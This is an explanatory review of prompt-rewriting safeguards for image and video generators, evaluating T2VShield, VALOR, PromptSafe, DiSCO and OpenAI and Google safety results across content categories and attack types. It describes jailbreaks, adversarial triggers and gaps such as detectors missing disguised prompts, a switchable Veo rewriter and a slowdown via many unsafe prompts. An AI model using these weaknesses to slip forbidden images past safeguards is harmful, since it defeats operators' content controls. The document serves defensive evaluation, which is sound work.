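# Testing whether a prompt-rewriting defence for image and video generators generalises across content categories and attack types

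## What rewriting defences do and what generalisation means

A text-to-image or text-to-video generator produces a picture or a clip from a written description, called the prompt. Companies that run these generators forbid some kinds of output, usually including sexual, violent and some political material, and add safeguards to enforce the ban. A rewriting defence, or rewriter, is a safeguard that replaces the user's prompt with a safer one before generation starts.

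Developers often claim that these defences "generalise", meaning roughly that they work on cases they weren't built for. The word covers several claims, and evidence for one can provide almost no support for another.

### From prompt to picture

Jing, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *PromptSafe*, describe the process for Stable Diffusion, a widely used open image generator. A text encoder turns the prompt into an array of numbers, the embedding. A denoiser then starts from random noise and cleans it up over many small steps, with the embedding steering each step. Finally a decoder converts the cleaned-up result into a visible image. Written as a formula:

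image = D( U( z, E(P) ) )

Here P is the prompt, E the text encoder, z the random noise, U the denoiser and D the decoder.

The words of the prompt affect the picture only through the prompt's embedding, E(P). Two prompts that look nothing alike to a person can have similar embeddings, in which case they tend to produce similar pictures. So a string that means nothing to a human moderator can still push the generator towards forbidden content.

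Unsafe output is harder to define for text-to-video systems than for image generators because the output is a sequence of frames. Liang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *T2VShield*, define an attack on a video generator as successful if at least one frame crosses a risk threshold. This rule is strict, but it still examines each frame separately. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues observe in *VSG-Safe* that sexual or violent content in generated video often spreads across frames, so a checker that looks at one frame at a time could miss it.

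### Where safeguards sit

An operator can intervene on the prompt, inside the model or on the finished output. Commercial products tend to intervene on both the prompt and the output. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, a language model first checks each request against policy and refuses those that violate it. A separate monitor then checks the text and images going into the generator, as well as the finished picture before the user sees it. For its video product Sora 2, OpenAI also screens both prompts and outputs, checking each output's frames, audio transcripts and text descriptions of the scene.

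Safeguards inside the model vary more. Some developers retrain the generator so that it can no longer draw certain things. PromptSafe leaves the generator's weights unchanged and adds learned numbers to the embedding. It is similar to a rewriter but isn't one, because it doesn't produce a readable new prompt. *GuardPaint* (Dhoot, Dhiman and colleagues, 2026) acts later still, monitoring half-finished images and repainting only the regions that look unsafe.

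A rewriter works on the prompt side, so it needs no access to the generator's internals, and an operator can put one in front of a closed commercial model. But a typical rewriter works on text and never inspects the image, so it can miss some innocent-looking words that produce sexual or violent images because the generator has learned to associate them strongly with such content.

### Blocking, rewriting and attack success

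A jailbreak is a prompt written to get forbidden output past the safeguards. Liang and colleagues define it as a prompt that scores below the text check's alarm threshold and produces output that scores above the risk threshold for harm. A prompt that asks for gore in plain words is harmful, but it isn't a jailbreak in this sense because the request isn't disguised.

A rewriting defence edits a suspicious prompt instead of blocking it. If a user asks for a battlefield at dawn with graphic wounds, a blocker returns nothing, while a rewriter would ideally remove the wounds, keep the battlefield and the dawn, and let generation go ahead.

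The main argument for rewriting prompts is that blocking also stops permitted requests. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025), which covers the model's image generation, gives figures from a test built from red-teamers' attempts. Blocking on prompts and outputs alone avoided unsafe output in 95.5% of cases. Letting the chat model refuse requests as well raised that to 97.1%, but wrongful refusals of permitted requests rose from 5.9% to 14.4%. That is a large increase for a safety gain of 1.6 percentage points, though whether it is worthwhile depends on the harm from unsafe outputs that would otherwise get through.

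A rewriter can leave a prompt's unsafe meaning in place, or it can remove content that the policy allows. Here, preserved meaning is how much of a prompt's permitted content survives rewriting. Users are less likely to notice an altered prompt than a blocked one, and may just conclude that the generator is bad at following instructions. Testers therefore need benign prompts, meaning ordinary ones that ask for nothing forbidden, as well as attacks.

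The usual measure of safety is the attack success rate, or ASR:

ASR = attack prompts that still yield unsafe output ÷ all attack prompts tried

A lower attack success rate (ASR) is better for the defender. A safety judge, which may be a classifier, a general-purpose model or a person, decides which outputs count as unsafe. Many papers use ASR for plain harmful prompts as well as for jailbreaks, so it can describe quite different tests.

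ASR also doesn't show how a system achieved its result. OpenAI's card for ChatGPT Images 2.5 reports a test that used prompts designed to provoke violations, and splits the outcomes into safe images, blocked attempts and unsafe images shown. For the model OpenAI calls Sunburst, unsafe images got through at similar rates for sexual prompts (0.52%) and political ones (0.35%). But the safeguards blocked 89.1% of the sexual prompts and only 9.2% of the political ones, while 90.4% of the political prompts produced safe images.

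A very low ASR can be a sign that a defence has damaged the generator. Liang and colleagues retrained CogVideoX, an open video generator, to answer harmful prompts with a warning clip, and ASR on their jailbreak set fell from 55.6% to 0.0%. The retrained model was safe partly because it generated much worse video. On benign prompts, a standard measure of distance from real video, where lower is better, rose from 474.6 to 1268.0.

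### Why "sexual, violent, political and adversarial triggers" is a mixed list

*T2VShield* describes a prompt rewriter for video generators and claims that it handles sexual, violent and political content as well as adversarial triggers. The first three are content categories, while adversarial triggers are a type of attack.

Content categories, such as sexual, violent and political, describe the harm that appears in the output. An attack type is a way of getting unsafe meaning past a safeguard, whatever the content. One example is an adversarial trigger, a string, often meaningless to people, that an attacker chose because it moves the generator towards unsafe output. That output always has some kind of content, so a tester can combine any category with any attack type. The table shows three of each, including the plain request, which hides nothing, as the baseline.

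| Content category | Plain request | Indirect wording | Adversarial trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | The words name the nudity | The words imply nudity without naming it | A string with no readable sexual sense yields nudity |
| Violent | The words name the injury | The words suggest injury through metaphor | A string with no readable violent sense yields gore |
| Political | The words name the forbidden figure or event | The words allude to the figure or event | A string that names nobody yields the figure or event |

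There are nine cells here, and a real policy would have many more. One good result for each of the four items on the list could fill as few as four cells. For example, if the triggers in the test were all meant to produce nudity, the result would not show what happens when a trigger is meant to produce political content.

The mixing is common and also occurs outside academic papers. OpenAI's results table for ChatGPT Images 2.5 has rows for categories such as sexual content, hate and violence, but its "Other" row combines jailbreak attempts with religious figures and compromising depictions of real people. On Sunburst, unsafe images got through for 1.64% of that row's prompts. Readers can't tell from this figure how often the jailbreaks succeeded or what content they were meant to produce.

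Averages can also hide gaps in generalisation. *DiSCO* (Zhang, Alfarra and colleagues, 2026) tests a defence that appends a protective suffix to the prompt. In its main result, average ASR fell from 32.9% to 18.8% across four generators, four existing defences and four attacks. But the judge was NudeNet, a nudity detector, so this figure covers only the sexual row of the grid. An average over four attacks could also fall substantially while one of them worked as well as before.

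### What "it generalises" can mean

The most modest claim is that a defence works on new prompts of a known kind. The category and the attack type both appeared during design, and only the particular prompts are new. This rules out simple memorisation, which is worth doing, but not much else. Jing and colleagues report a result of roughly this sort for PromptSafe. They had trained it on sexual content among other things, and then tried it on MMA, a separate set of prompts for sexual images. The unsafe share fell from 88.0% on the undefended generator to 1.5%. (The MMA prompts come from a published attack method, so the result also bears a little on attack types.)

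A claim about new categories is stronger and requires a held-out test on material that played no part in designing or tuning the defence. There is no general reason to expect success on new prompts to carry over to new categories. A rewriter can become very good at spotting descriptions of bodies without learning which political scenes an operator forbids, because that depends on the operator's policy and can't be worked out from examples of nudity.

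Jing and colleagues also ran this test, training PromptSafe on sexual, violent, political and disturbing content, then testing it on self-harm, shocking content, hate, illegal activity and harassment. It reduced the unsafe share of images from 14.5% to 2.0% on the five new categories, and from 38.19% to an average of 2.36% on the trained ones. PromptSafe therefore removed about 86% of unsafe outputs in the new categories, which is still a good result and only modestly below the 94% or so it removed in the trained ones. However, one of the five categories may not have been very new, because "shocking" is close to "disturbing".

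Generalising to new attack types is a separate problem, because an attack can keep the content category the same while removing the evidence a defence relies on. Liang and colleagues' tests of keyword blocking on CogVideoX show this fairly clearly. Blocking prompts that contained listed words cut ASR by nearly half on plain descriptions of harmful content, from 47.8% to 25.4%, but by only about a fifth on jailbreak prompts, from 55.6% to 44.1%. The comparison is rough, since the plain set had only 50 prompts against 280 in the jailbreak set and the two came from different collections. Still, a smaller reduction on jailbreak prompts is what one would expect of a defence that depends on visible words.

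A language-model rewriter should handle metaphor and allusion better than a keyword list does, but it is less clear that it can handle triggers. The rewriter and the generator's text encoder are different models, so a string that strongly affects the encoder may be noise to the rewriter. The rewriter might delete the string, which would block the attack by accident, or copy it into the new prompt. Finding out which happens requires a test with triggers.

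Such tests need strong attacks. When Jing and colleagues tested PromptSafe against two jailbreak methods, 1.25% and 0.42% of outputs were unsafe. But the same methods had succeeded only 13.75% and 8.40% of the time on the undefended generator. Most of the attack prompts failed even without a defence, so the low rates with PromptSafe are weaker evidence for it than they appear.

All the results so far come from fixed attack sets, lists of prompts made in advance and not changed in response to the defence. Real attackers can change their prompts, and Liang and colleagues assume one who can't see inside the system but can watch its outputs and keep revising. An adaptive attack is one adjusted to the particular defence under test, and resistance to it is the hardest of these claims to support. A defence can stop every attack on a published list and still have a weakness nobody has looked for,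 because the people who wrote the list were trying to beat something else. OpenAI acknowledges this limit in its Images 2.5 card, which restricts its findings to a fixed adversarial test set and the configurations tested.

Jing and colleagues attacked their own defence, PromptSafe. The share of unsafe outputs rose from 6.25% to 9.13% when they interfered with the training of its protective numbers, and to 11.00% when they misled the component that decides how strongly to apply them. Both attacks assume access to the system's internals, which a member of the public typing prompts wouldn't have, so the results are little guide to what a determined user could do without it.

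A fifth claim is that a defence transfers to a new generator. This claim is independent of the other four, because the generator can change while the prompts, categories and attacks stay the same. PromptSafe's learned numbers, trained on one version of Stable Diffusion, kept working on another version with the same text encoder. They still gave some protection on versions with a different encoder, but less.

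One advantage of rewriters is that they output ordinary text, which any generator can take as input. But generators differ in what they produce from the same neutral words, so a rewritten prompt that gives a harmless image on one system may give a harmful one on another.

It also matters whether developers moved a finished defence to the new generator or rebuilt it there. Jing and colleagues did both, and when they trained PromptSafe separately for each of four Stable Diffusion versions, it worked well on all of them. That result supports the method, but an operator can't infer from it how a finished defence will perform on a generator it wasn't built for. Repeating a method on a new generator doesn't always work well either. The retraining that reduced ASR to 0.0% on CogVideoX left it at 34.3% on Open-Sora, another open video generator, with jailbreak prompts from the same benchmark.

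## Rewriting prompts with a language model

A general-purpose language model can rewrite prompts by following written instructions, without extra training. The designer must decide which prompts go to the model, what the instructions contain and what happens if the new prompt also looks unsafe. T2VShield, built for video, and VALOR, built for still images, make these choices differently, so they are likely to fail in different cases.

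### How T2VShield rewrites a prompt

T2VShield has no filter in front of its rewriter, so every prompt goes through it. Liang and colleagues use a multimodal language model, meaning one that can take in pictures as well as text. In most of their experiments this is LLaVA, an open model with about 7 billion parameters. The model reasons in writing before it answers (chain-of-thought prompting), and the work has four stages:

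1. **Interpret.** The model writes out what the prompt literally describes and what the user seems to want, including anything the wording only implies.
2. **List risky elements.** From this interpretation, the model lists the parts that could lead to unsafe output and plans how to deal with each.
3. **Rewrite.** The model removes those parts, replaces them or makes them more abstract, and tries to keep everything else.
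4. **Self-check.** The model examines the new prompt for remaining risk. If it finds any, T2VShield rejects the request and the generator receives nothing.

For the earlier prompt of a battlefield at dawn with graphic wounds, the model might first identify the user's aim as showing the suffering war causes. It would then list the wounds as the risky element and plan to suggest them indirectly. The new prompt could describe exhausted soldiers and abandoned helmets in the dawn light, and it would presumably pass the self-check.

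In the second stage, the model works from its own written interpretation rather than directly from the prompt. An engineer can read the interpretation to see why a phrase disappeared, but an early misreading also carries forward. If the model takes a metaphor literally, it leaves the unsafe meaning off its list of risky elements and is unlikely to remove it later.

The self-check offers limited protection against such misreadings because the same model carries it out and will probably miss any hidden meaning it missed the first time. The self-check also covers only text, so T2VShield has a separate output stage that examines the finished video and can reject it.

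T2VShield's pseudocode and its published prompt template differ on when the model checks its rewrite, so anyone rebuilding the defence will have to choose between them. In the pseudocode, the model checks the finished rewrite, but in the nine-step template it checks at step eight, before writing the final sentence at step nine. The pseudocode's order seems safer because the check can also catch mistakes the model makes when writing the final text.

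### How T2VShield picks its examples

Liang and colleagues report that models given only abstract safety rules often rewrote prompts badly, and that weaker ones struggled with complicated prompts even when they reasoned step by step. T2VShield therefore also gives the model examples that resemble the user's prompt. This is a form of retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program looks up relevant material and adds it to the model's input.

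The examples come from SafeWatch, a large dataset for testing video safety. Liang and colleagues selected 143 clean items and 717 harmful ones, each consisting of a video and its description. For every item, the program computes an embedding of the description and another of the video, which it gets by averaging the embeddings of four frames. It then compares items with each other:

sim(s, k) = 0.7 × text similarity + 0.3 × image similarity

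Both parts are cosine similarities, which measure how closely two embeddings point in the same direction. A value of 1 means the same direction, and a value near 0 means no particular relation.

The program links similar items into a network. It links two items with the same label, both clean or both harmful, if their similarity is above 0.7. It links a clean item to a harmful one if their similarity is above 0.3.

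When a user's prompt arrives, the program scores the harmful items and retrieves those with the highest scores:

score(s) = cos(x, s) + λ × (1/|N|) × Σ [ link(s, k) × sim(s, k) ], summing over every k in N

The terms are:

- **s** is the harmful item that the program is scoring.
- **cos(x, s)** is the cosine similarity between the user's prompt, x, and the item's description.
- **N** is the set of other items that the program compares with s, and |N| is the number of items in it.
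- **link(s, k)** is 1 if s and k have a same-label link and 0 otherwise.
- **sim(s, k)** is the combined text and image similarity given above.
- **λ** sets how much the links count. Liang and colleagues use 0.2.

An item scores well if its description resembles the prompt, and it gets a bonus for being typical of a group of harmful items. Suppose one item has a text similarity of 0.60 to the prompt and has links to four of the ten items in N, each with a similarity of 0.8. The bonus is 0.2 × (4 × 0.8) ÷ 10 = 0.064, and the score is 0.664. The item therefore ranks above one that has a text similarity of 0.64 but no links.

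The bonus cannot exceed 0.2, so the choice depends mostly on resemblance in wording. The user's prompt has no video attached, and the images in the pool affect the choice only through the links. This reliance on wording may be a weakness against adversarial triggers. A string with no readable meaning does not resemble any particular description, but the program still returns the highest-scoring harmful items, which may be unrelated to what the string makes the generator draw.

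For each harmful item it retrieves, the program also picks the clean item with the strongest link to it. The rewriter then receives an unsafe scene and a fairly similar safe one, and ideally learns from the contrast what to change. The similarity of the two scenes depends on the pool, which has about five harmful items for every clean one. Many harmful items must therefore share a clean partner or have none, and a similarity of just over 0.3 is enough for a match.

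### How VALOR decides what to rewrite

*Value-Aligned Prompt Moderation via Zero-Shot Agentic Rewriting for Safe Image Generation* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents VALOR, which puts a detector in front of the language model and rewrites only the prompts that the detector flags. All other prompts go to the image generator unchanged.

The detector flags a prompt if any of three checks finds a problem:

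- **Keywords.** VALOR looks for any of more than 150 blocked terms. Many are plainly sexual or violent, but the list also contains "baby", "knife", "tutorial" and "methods", so a request for a baby asleep in a garden would go to the rewriter.
- **Similarity.** VALOR computes an embedding of the whole prompt and compares it with embeddings of known unsafe phrases. It flags the prompt if the highest cosine similarity is above 0.32. This check can catch a paraphrase that uses none of the blocked words.
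- **Values.** VALOR looks for acts that don't suit a place. One list has more than 200 sensitive places, such as courthouses, churches and schools, and another has unsuitable acts, such as drinking, vandalising and making jokes. The check flags a prompt only if it is close enough to an entry on both lists. Zhao and colleagues describe this threshold as depending on context and don't give a number, which makes the check hard to reproduce.

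A fourth check looks for prohibitions. Image generators handle negation badly, so a prompt saying that something is forbidden can produce a picture of it. In VALOR's pseudocode, this check runs only on prompts that the detector has flagged, and it helps to choose the instruction. Zhao and colleagues describe the check inconsistently. They present it as an analysis of the sentence's grammar in the main text, but mention both a language-model classifier and simple pattern matching in the appendix.

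The language model then receives one of three instructions. If the prompt contains a prohibition, the model must rewrite it as a request for a prohibition sign with bold lettering and a crossed-out symbol. If the values check flagged the prompt, the model must assess whether the behaviour suits the setting and suggest a more appropriate version. Any other flagged prompt gets a general safety instruction that lists six kinds of content to remove and some words to avoid, and recommends artistic or abstract language.

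A prompt with several problems gets only one instruction. If it contains a blocked word and puts an unsuitable act in a sensitive place, the pseudocode selects the instruction about settings, which has no list of forbidden content. A capable model may remove the blocked content anyway, but testers should include some mixed prompts to check.

VALOR checks the image after generation. If the image looks unsafe, VALOR adds a phrase to the prompt asking for a respectful illustration and generates a second image. This happens whether or not the detector flagged the original prompt, so an attack that gets past the detector can still fail at this stage. However, the pseudocode returns the second image whether or not it is safe, and only records the result of the check. An operator who wanted a firm guarantee would need to add a final step that blocks unsafe images. T2VShield, by contrast, can refuse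 a request before or after generation.

### What the detector misses

A detector is useful because most users aren't attacking anything, and rewriting all their prompts takes time and risks changing permitted requests for no benefit. VALOR added 0.6 to 2.5 seconds per prompt in Zhao and colleagues' tests, depending on the language model and the image generator. T2VShield took about 17 seconds per prompt in Liang and colleagues' tests, but this includes checking the video, and the hardware was different.

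Zhao and colleagues measured the detector's contribution by removing parts of VALOR one at a time. They tested on their own set of 412 prompts about behaviour in sensitive places, about 63% of which were violations, and used a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek chat model as the rewriter.

| Version of VALOR | Violations missed | Permitted prompts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 11.2% | 6.5% |
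| Without the keyword check | 13.5% | 7.2% |
| Without the similarity check | 16.6% | 4.6% |
| Without the values check | 12.7% | 8.5% |
| Rewriting every prompt | 0.0% | 100.0% |

Rewriting every prompt misses nothing by definition. The other column is also 100% by definition, because it counts every permitted prompt sent to the rewriter, including any that came back almost unchanged. It doesn't measure how many pictures the rewriter spoiled.

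Removing the values check raised the miss rate by only 1.5 percentage points, or about four prompts, which is surprising because the test set matches the check's purpose. Removing the similarity check had a larger effect, about 14 prompts. The values check may add little because many prompts describing unsuitable acts also resemble the unsafe phrases used by the similarity check.

The choice of language model affects detection as well as the quality of the rewriting. On a second set of 452 prompts, many with ambiguous intent, VALOR missed at most 3.9% of the prompts it should have caught when it used the DeepSeek model. When it used Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat, a much smaller model, it missed between 31.0% and 33.3%.

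These miss rates come from ordinary prompts that happen to break a rule. Attackers choose their wording to avoid detection, so the miss rate for attacks could be much higher. Triggers are an obvious worry, because they needn't contain a blocked word or resemble an unsafe phrase. (VALOR's published results on such attacks are nevertheless very good.)

### A formula for the overall failure rate

A short calculation shows how much the detector matters. Take a set of attack prompts and define:

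- **d** as the share of attack prompts that the defence rewrites
- **a** as the unsafe rate among the attack prompts it lets through unchanged
- **r** as the unsafe rate among the attack prompts it rewrites
- **u** as the unsafe rate over all the attack prompts, which is the ASR

Suppose there are n attack prompts. The defence rewrites dn of them, and r × dn of those produce unsafe output. It lets the other (1 − d)n through, and a × (1 − d)n of those produce unsafe output. Adding the two and dividing by n gives:

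u = (1 − d)a + dr

The following numbers are illustrative and don't come from any experiment. Suppose 70% of attacks succeed without rewriting (a = 0.7) and 5% succeed after rewriting (r = 0.05). If the detector flags 90% of the attacks, then u = 0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.115, so 11.5% of attacks succeed overall. If it flags 40%, u = 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.44, or 44%.

The rewriter is equally good in both cases, but the attacker does almost four times as well in the second. Replacing it with a perfect rewriter would barely help, as the last column of this table shows:

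| Share of attacks rewritten (d) | ASR with r = 0.05 | ASR with a perfect rewriter (r = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5.0% | 0.0% |
| 90% | 11.5% | 7.0% |
| 40% | 44.0% | 42.0% |
| 0% | 70.0% | 70.0% |

*Illustrative figures, all with a = 0.7.*

u can't fall below (1 − d)a, however good the rewriter is. A developer who collects flagged prompts and shows that the rewriter makes nearly all of them safe has measured r, but can infer almost nothing about u without also knowing d for the attacks in question.

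The formula also helps developers identify which component is failing. An ASR of 11.5% could come from a detector that misses a tenth of the attacks, as above, or from a system that rewrites everything and fails 11.5% of the time. Developers would need to improve the detector in the first case and the rewriter in the second, but they can't tell which case they have if testers report only the ASR. The three quantities can also change separately across the grid of categories and attack types. Moving from sexual to political content might lower d because the keyword lists don't cover the new subject, while r stays about the same because the language model rewrites political prompts well when the detector flags them.

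In the formula, a isn't necessarily the ASR of the undefended generator. Detectors tend to catch the most blatant prompts, and the ones they miss may succeed more or less often than average, so testers should measure a on the missed prompts. A system such as VALOR also checks the finished image, so testers should measure a and r on the output the user would see after that check.

T2VShield sends every prompt to the rewriter, so d = 1 and u = r. There is no separate detector, so the language model itself has to detect a problem in the prompt before it can fix it. If it returns an attack prompt more or less unchanged, the failure shows up in r.

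### Where designers' knowledge of categories enters

Zhao and colleagues call VALOR "zero-shot", meaning they didn't train the language model on examples of the task. T2VShield needs no training either. But the designers' ideas about what is unsafe enter both systems in several other places, so each system may still favour particular kinds of content, and a test of either one isn't necessarily a test of generalisation.

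| Where knowledge enters | T2VShield | VALOR |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | A fixed menu of risk labels, and a self-check that names kinds of forbidden content | Three instructions, one of which names six kinds of content |
| Keyword lists | None | Blocked terms, sensitive places and unsuitable acts |
| Examples | 143 clean and 717 harmful items, retrieved to match the prompt | A fixed set of unsafe phrases for the similarity check |
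| Thresholds | 0.7 and 0.3 for linking examples | 0.32 for similarity, and a variable threshold for values |

Each of these can make a system look more general than it is. If VALOR does well on violent prompts, that is partly because someone put violent words in its keyword list. The result is still useful to an operator who wants to block violent images, but it is weak evidence that VALOR would handle a category nobody had listed.

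VALOR's lists contain political entries, including parliaments, embassies, national symbols and portraits of leaders, but these are on the list of sensitive places, so they count only in combination with an unsuitable act. For example, VALOR's values check can flag a drunken party in a parliament. A prompt that shows a political figure or event the operator has banned may contain no unsuitable act, in which case the check would have no basis for flagging it. A test set made up of the first kind of political prompt would therefore give a misleading impression of how VALOR handles the second.

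Retrieved examples raise a similar problem for T2VShield. If the pool contains nothing from a new category, the program will retrieve harmful items from other categories instead. These might help by prompting the model to check for hidden harm in general, but they might also lead it to check for the wrong thing, such as blood in a scene where the problem is the identity of the person shown.

A developer who tries several thresholds and keeps the one that works best on some set of prompts has used those prompts in the design, even if no model was trained on them, so results on them are no longer a held-out test. The best threshold may also differ between categories, for example if political prompts tend to lie further from the reference phrases than sexual ones do.

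There is still good reason to expect some generalisation. Large language models learn from a great deal of text about violence, sex and politics, and their developers have usually trained them to recognise harmful requests. A model may therefore recognise kinds of harm that the defence's designer did not list. This is the main advantage of a language model over a keyword filter, but VALOR loses part of it because it applies its full rewriting instructions only to prompts that the detector has flagged.

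The same advantage makes a strict held-out test impossible, because nobody outside the company that built the language model can be sure what was in its training data. Testers can still hold a category out of the parts that the designer controls, by removing it from the instructions, keyword lists and examples and setting the thresholds without looking at prompts from that category. If performance on the category stays high, the defence probably relies on the language model's general knowledge, and if it collapses, the defence probably relied on the lists.

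### Rewriting in OpenAI and Google products

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes an image product with an instant mode and a thinking mode, which adds reasoning and tools such as web search before it makes the picture. OpenAI trained the thinking model to transform adversarial requests into safe ones. The model that handles the request therefore does the rewriting itself, whereas T2VShield and VALOR add a separate component.

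OpenAI tested both modes with 3,112 prompts designed to produce forbidden images. An automated grader identified which images broke the rules, using the consensus of ten judgements. OpenAI also measured how many of those images its prompt and image checks would have caught.

| | Instant mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Images that broke the rules, before blocking | 22.0% | 6.7% |
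| Share of those caught by the prompt check | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Share of those caught by the image check | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Share of those caught by either check | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Unsafe images left, as a share of all images | 0.87% | 0.84% |

Thinking mode produced less than a third as many forbidden images, which OpenAI attributes to the model's training to transform requests. Yet the share of unsafe images remaining after the checks was almost the same, because the checks caught a smaller proportion of what thinking mode produced. The prompt check's catch rate fell most. A plausible explanation is that the model had already dealt with the obvious requests, leaving those that looked innocent in writing.

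When a rewriter and a classifier are good at the same prompts, adding the rewriter to a system that already has the classifier helps less than their separate results suggest. If the checks had still caught 96.1% of forbidden images, those let through in thinking mode would have made up about 0.26% of all its images. The actual share was more than three times as high. Users may still gain from rewriting, because they get a picture more often instead of a refusal.

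The comparison is limited because the modes differ in more than rewriting. OpenAI also ran the same prompts repeatedly in thinking mode because the first run produced so few forbidden images. The card doesn't divide these results by content category or attack type, so they can't show whether the learned rewriting generalises across either. The card also doesn't measure whether rewriting preserves a prompt's meaning.

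OpenAI's later card for ChatGPT Images 2.5 states that the safeguards rest on the same foundations as those of Images 2.0. It describes refusals and blocking but doesn't mention rewriting. In OpenAI's tests, 77.0% of adversarial prompts given to the Sunburst model led to safe images. The model may have transformed some of those requests, and other attacks may have failed without any rewriting, but the published figures don't separate the two. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page also lists a newer card, for ChatGPT Images 2.6.

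Google offers a prompt rewriter with its video generator Veo. Google Cloud's *Turn off Veo on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform's prompt rewriter* shows how to disable it by setting `enhance_prompt` to false in a request to Veo 2. A separate Google Cloud page, *Responsible AI and usage guidelines*, describes safety filters that check prompts for harmful categories such as violent, sexual, derogatory and toxic content.

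An operator shouldn't count a rewriter as a safeguard if the person sending the prompt can switch it off. It can still affect a safety test, since any rewriter may accidentally remove or weaken an attack, or make an implied meaning explicit. Testers who use Veo through this interface should record whether the rewriter was on, and preferably run each prompt with and without it.

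## Rewriting guided by generated images or inside the text encoder

T2VShield and VALOR choose what to change based on the prompt's text, so they can miss an unsafe meaning that isn't apparent from the wording. DiSCO generates images and uses them to choose words to add to the prompt. PromptGuard, PromptSafe and SafeGuider work with the text encoder's embeddings.

### Why safe-looking text can produce unsafe images

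Some innocent-looking words produce unsafe images because of associations the generator learned in training. *Beyond the Safety Tax* (2025), which proposes an external safety module for image generators, includes a test set of 50 short prompts, one for each of the 50 largest economies. These prompts reliably lead generators to produce nude or otherwise unsafe images.

Adversarial triggers exploit the text encoder. The encoder splits a prompt into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and adds a marker at the end. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, each token becomes a list of 768 numbers. *SafeGuider* (Qi, Tang and colleagues, 2025) found that the end marker collects information from every token, so its numbers summarise the whole prompt. An attacker can search for a trigger whose summary resembles that of a forbidden request.

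Qi and colleagues compared these summaries for ordinary captions, prompts that hide their meaning behind innocent words, and prompts containing adversarial triggers. They measured the difference with maximum mean discrepancy, which is 0 when two groups have the same distribution and grows as they differ. The discrepancy was 0.496 between captions and indirectly worded prompts, and 0.993 between captions and prompts with triggers. The prompts with triggers, which people find hardest to read, were therefore easier to distinguish from captions inside the encoder than the indirectly worded ones.

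That is encouraging for defences that work there, but all the triggers came from one attack method, and the benign prompts were normal English captions. The gap may partly reflect the difference between nonsense and English rather than between harmful and harmless prompts. Testing harmless nonsense prompts would help settle this.

### How DiSCO searches for safer wording

DiSCO adds 12 tokens to the end of a prompt and chooses them according to what the generator draws. It works as follows:

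1. The system generates an image from the user's prompt, and a detector checks it. If the image looks safe, the user receives it and DiSCO does nothing.
2. If the image looks unsafe, a language model (Llama 3 8B) proposes four possible next tokens, which gives four candidate prompts.
3. The generator draws a rough image from each candidate, and a program scores the images.
4. The program keeps the four best candidates, and the language model proposes four continuations of each. This repeats until the candidates have 12 extra tokens.
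5. The generator draws a full-quality image from the candidate with the highest score.

Beam search keeps several partial answers at each step, so it is less likely than a search that keeps only one to get stuck with a word that looks good early but leads to a poor answer.

The score depends on reference images from the system that DiSCO protects. Zhang and colleagues generated these from I2P, a collection of 4,703 prompts from real users, covering seven categories of harm. Three annotators labelled the images, and DiSCO uses 25 safe and 25 unsafe ones for each system. The annotators all agreed on 81.0% of the images that none of them had marked as uncertain, so people often disagree about what counts as unsafe.

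The score for a candidate prompt is:

J = (1 − λ) × S − λ × U

S is the average cosine similarity between the candidate's image and eight safe reference images, which the program draws at random at each step. U is the same average for eight unsafe images. The image embeddings come from CLIP, a model that represents images and text as vectors in the same space. The weight λ is normally 0.5, so closeness to safe images and distance from unsafe ones count equally.

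Suppose one candidate's image has S = 0.70 and U = 0.60. Its score is 0.35 − 0.30 = 0.05. Another has S = 0.66 and U = 0.50, so its score is 0.33 − 0.25 = 0.08. The second wins even though it looks less like the safe images, because it also looks much less like the unsafe ones. (These values are only illustrative.)

The search is slow because it generates 180 candidate images for each treated prompt, 4 in the first step and 4 × 4 = 16 in each of the other 11. Zhang and colleagues save time by using only four denoising steps per candidate, but a treated prompt still took between 72 and 140 seconds, depending on the system and the hardware. On Flux, a newer generator that already needs few steps, a rough image takes as long as a finished one, and the search takes about 190 times as long as generating a single image.

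Most prompts don't need treatment, so the average cost is much lower. If ρ is the share of prompts that the detector flags, then:

average time = ordinary generation time + ρ × search time

On Stable Diffusion 1.4, generating an ordinary image took 2.8 seconds, and treating a prompt with DiSCO took 72 seconds. If 1% of prompts need treatment, the average time per prompt rises by only about 0.7 seconds, but if half do, it rises by 36 seconds. Someone could therefore slow down a service fairly easily by sending it many unsafe prompts. On a video generator, DiSCO would have to make 180 clips for every treated prompt, which seems impractical for now.

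DiSCO adds words to a prompt without deleting any, so a trigger stays in and the added words have to outweigh it. The user's original text also stays intact, but the picture can still change. Zhang and colleagues found that the added words occasionally brought in popular cartoon characters, which dominated the image. When they applied DiSCO to 100 ordinary captions, a standard measure of how well pictures match their captions fell by 4.7% on undefended generators and by 5.6% on defended ones. In normal use, few benign prompts would be affected, because the search runs only after the detector flags an image.

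### DiSCO's results against nudity attacks

DiSCO's main result, a fall in average ASR from 32.9% to 18.8%, covers all 32 combinations of eight systems and four attacks. Four of the systems are undefended generators. The other four are existing defences applied to Stable Diffusion 1.4, so the average doesn't show how well DiSCO works on defended versions of newer generators.

| System | ASR before DiSCO | ASR with DiSCO |
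|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 67.1% | 46.2% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.0 | 42.7% | 28.1% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 18.9% | 9.8% |
| Flux | 40.7% | 22.1% |
| SLD-Max defence | 40.7% | 23.0% |
| SAFREE defence | 28.3% | 12.6% |
| RECE defence | 12.7% | 4.0% |
| ESD defence | 11.7% | 4.8% |

All four attacks try to produce nudity, and the same nudity detector both starts the search and judges the final image. The attacks' success rates also differ widely. On Stable Diffusion 1.4 with DiSCO, Ring-A-Bell still succeeded with 73.7% of its prompts, while P4D succeeded with only 14.1%.

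Zhang and colleagues count successes in a way that somewhat favours DiSCO. DiSCO treats only the prompts whose first image was unsafe, and all the others count as safe. The second attempt can therefore lower the ASR but can't raise it. Generation starts from random noise, so some unsafe prompts might well give a safe image on a second try even without DiSCO.

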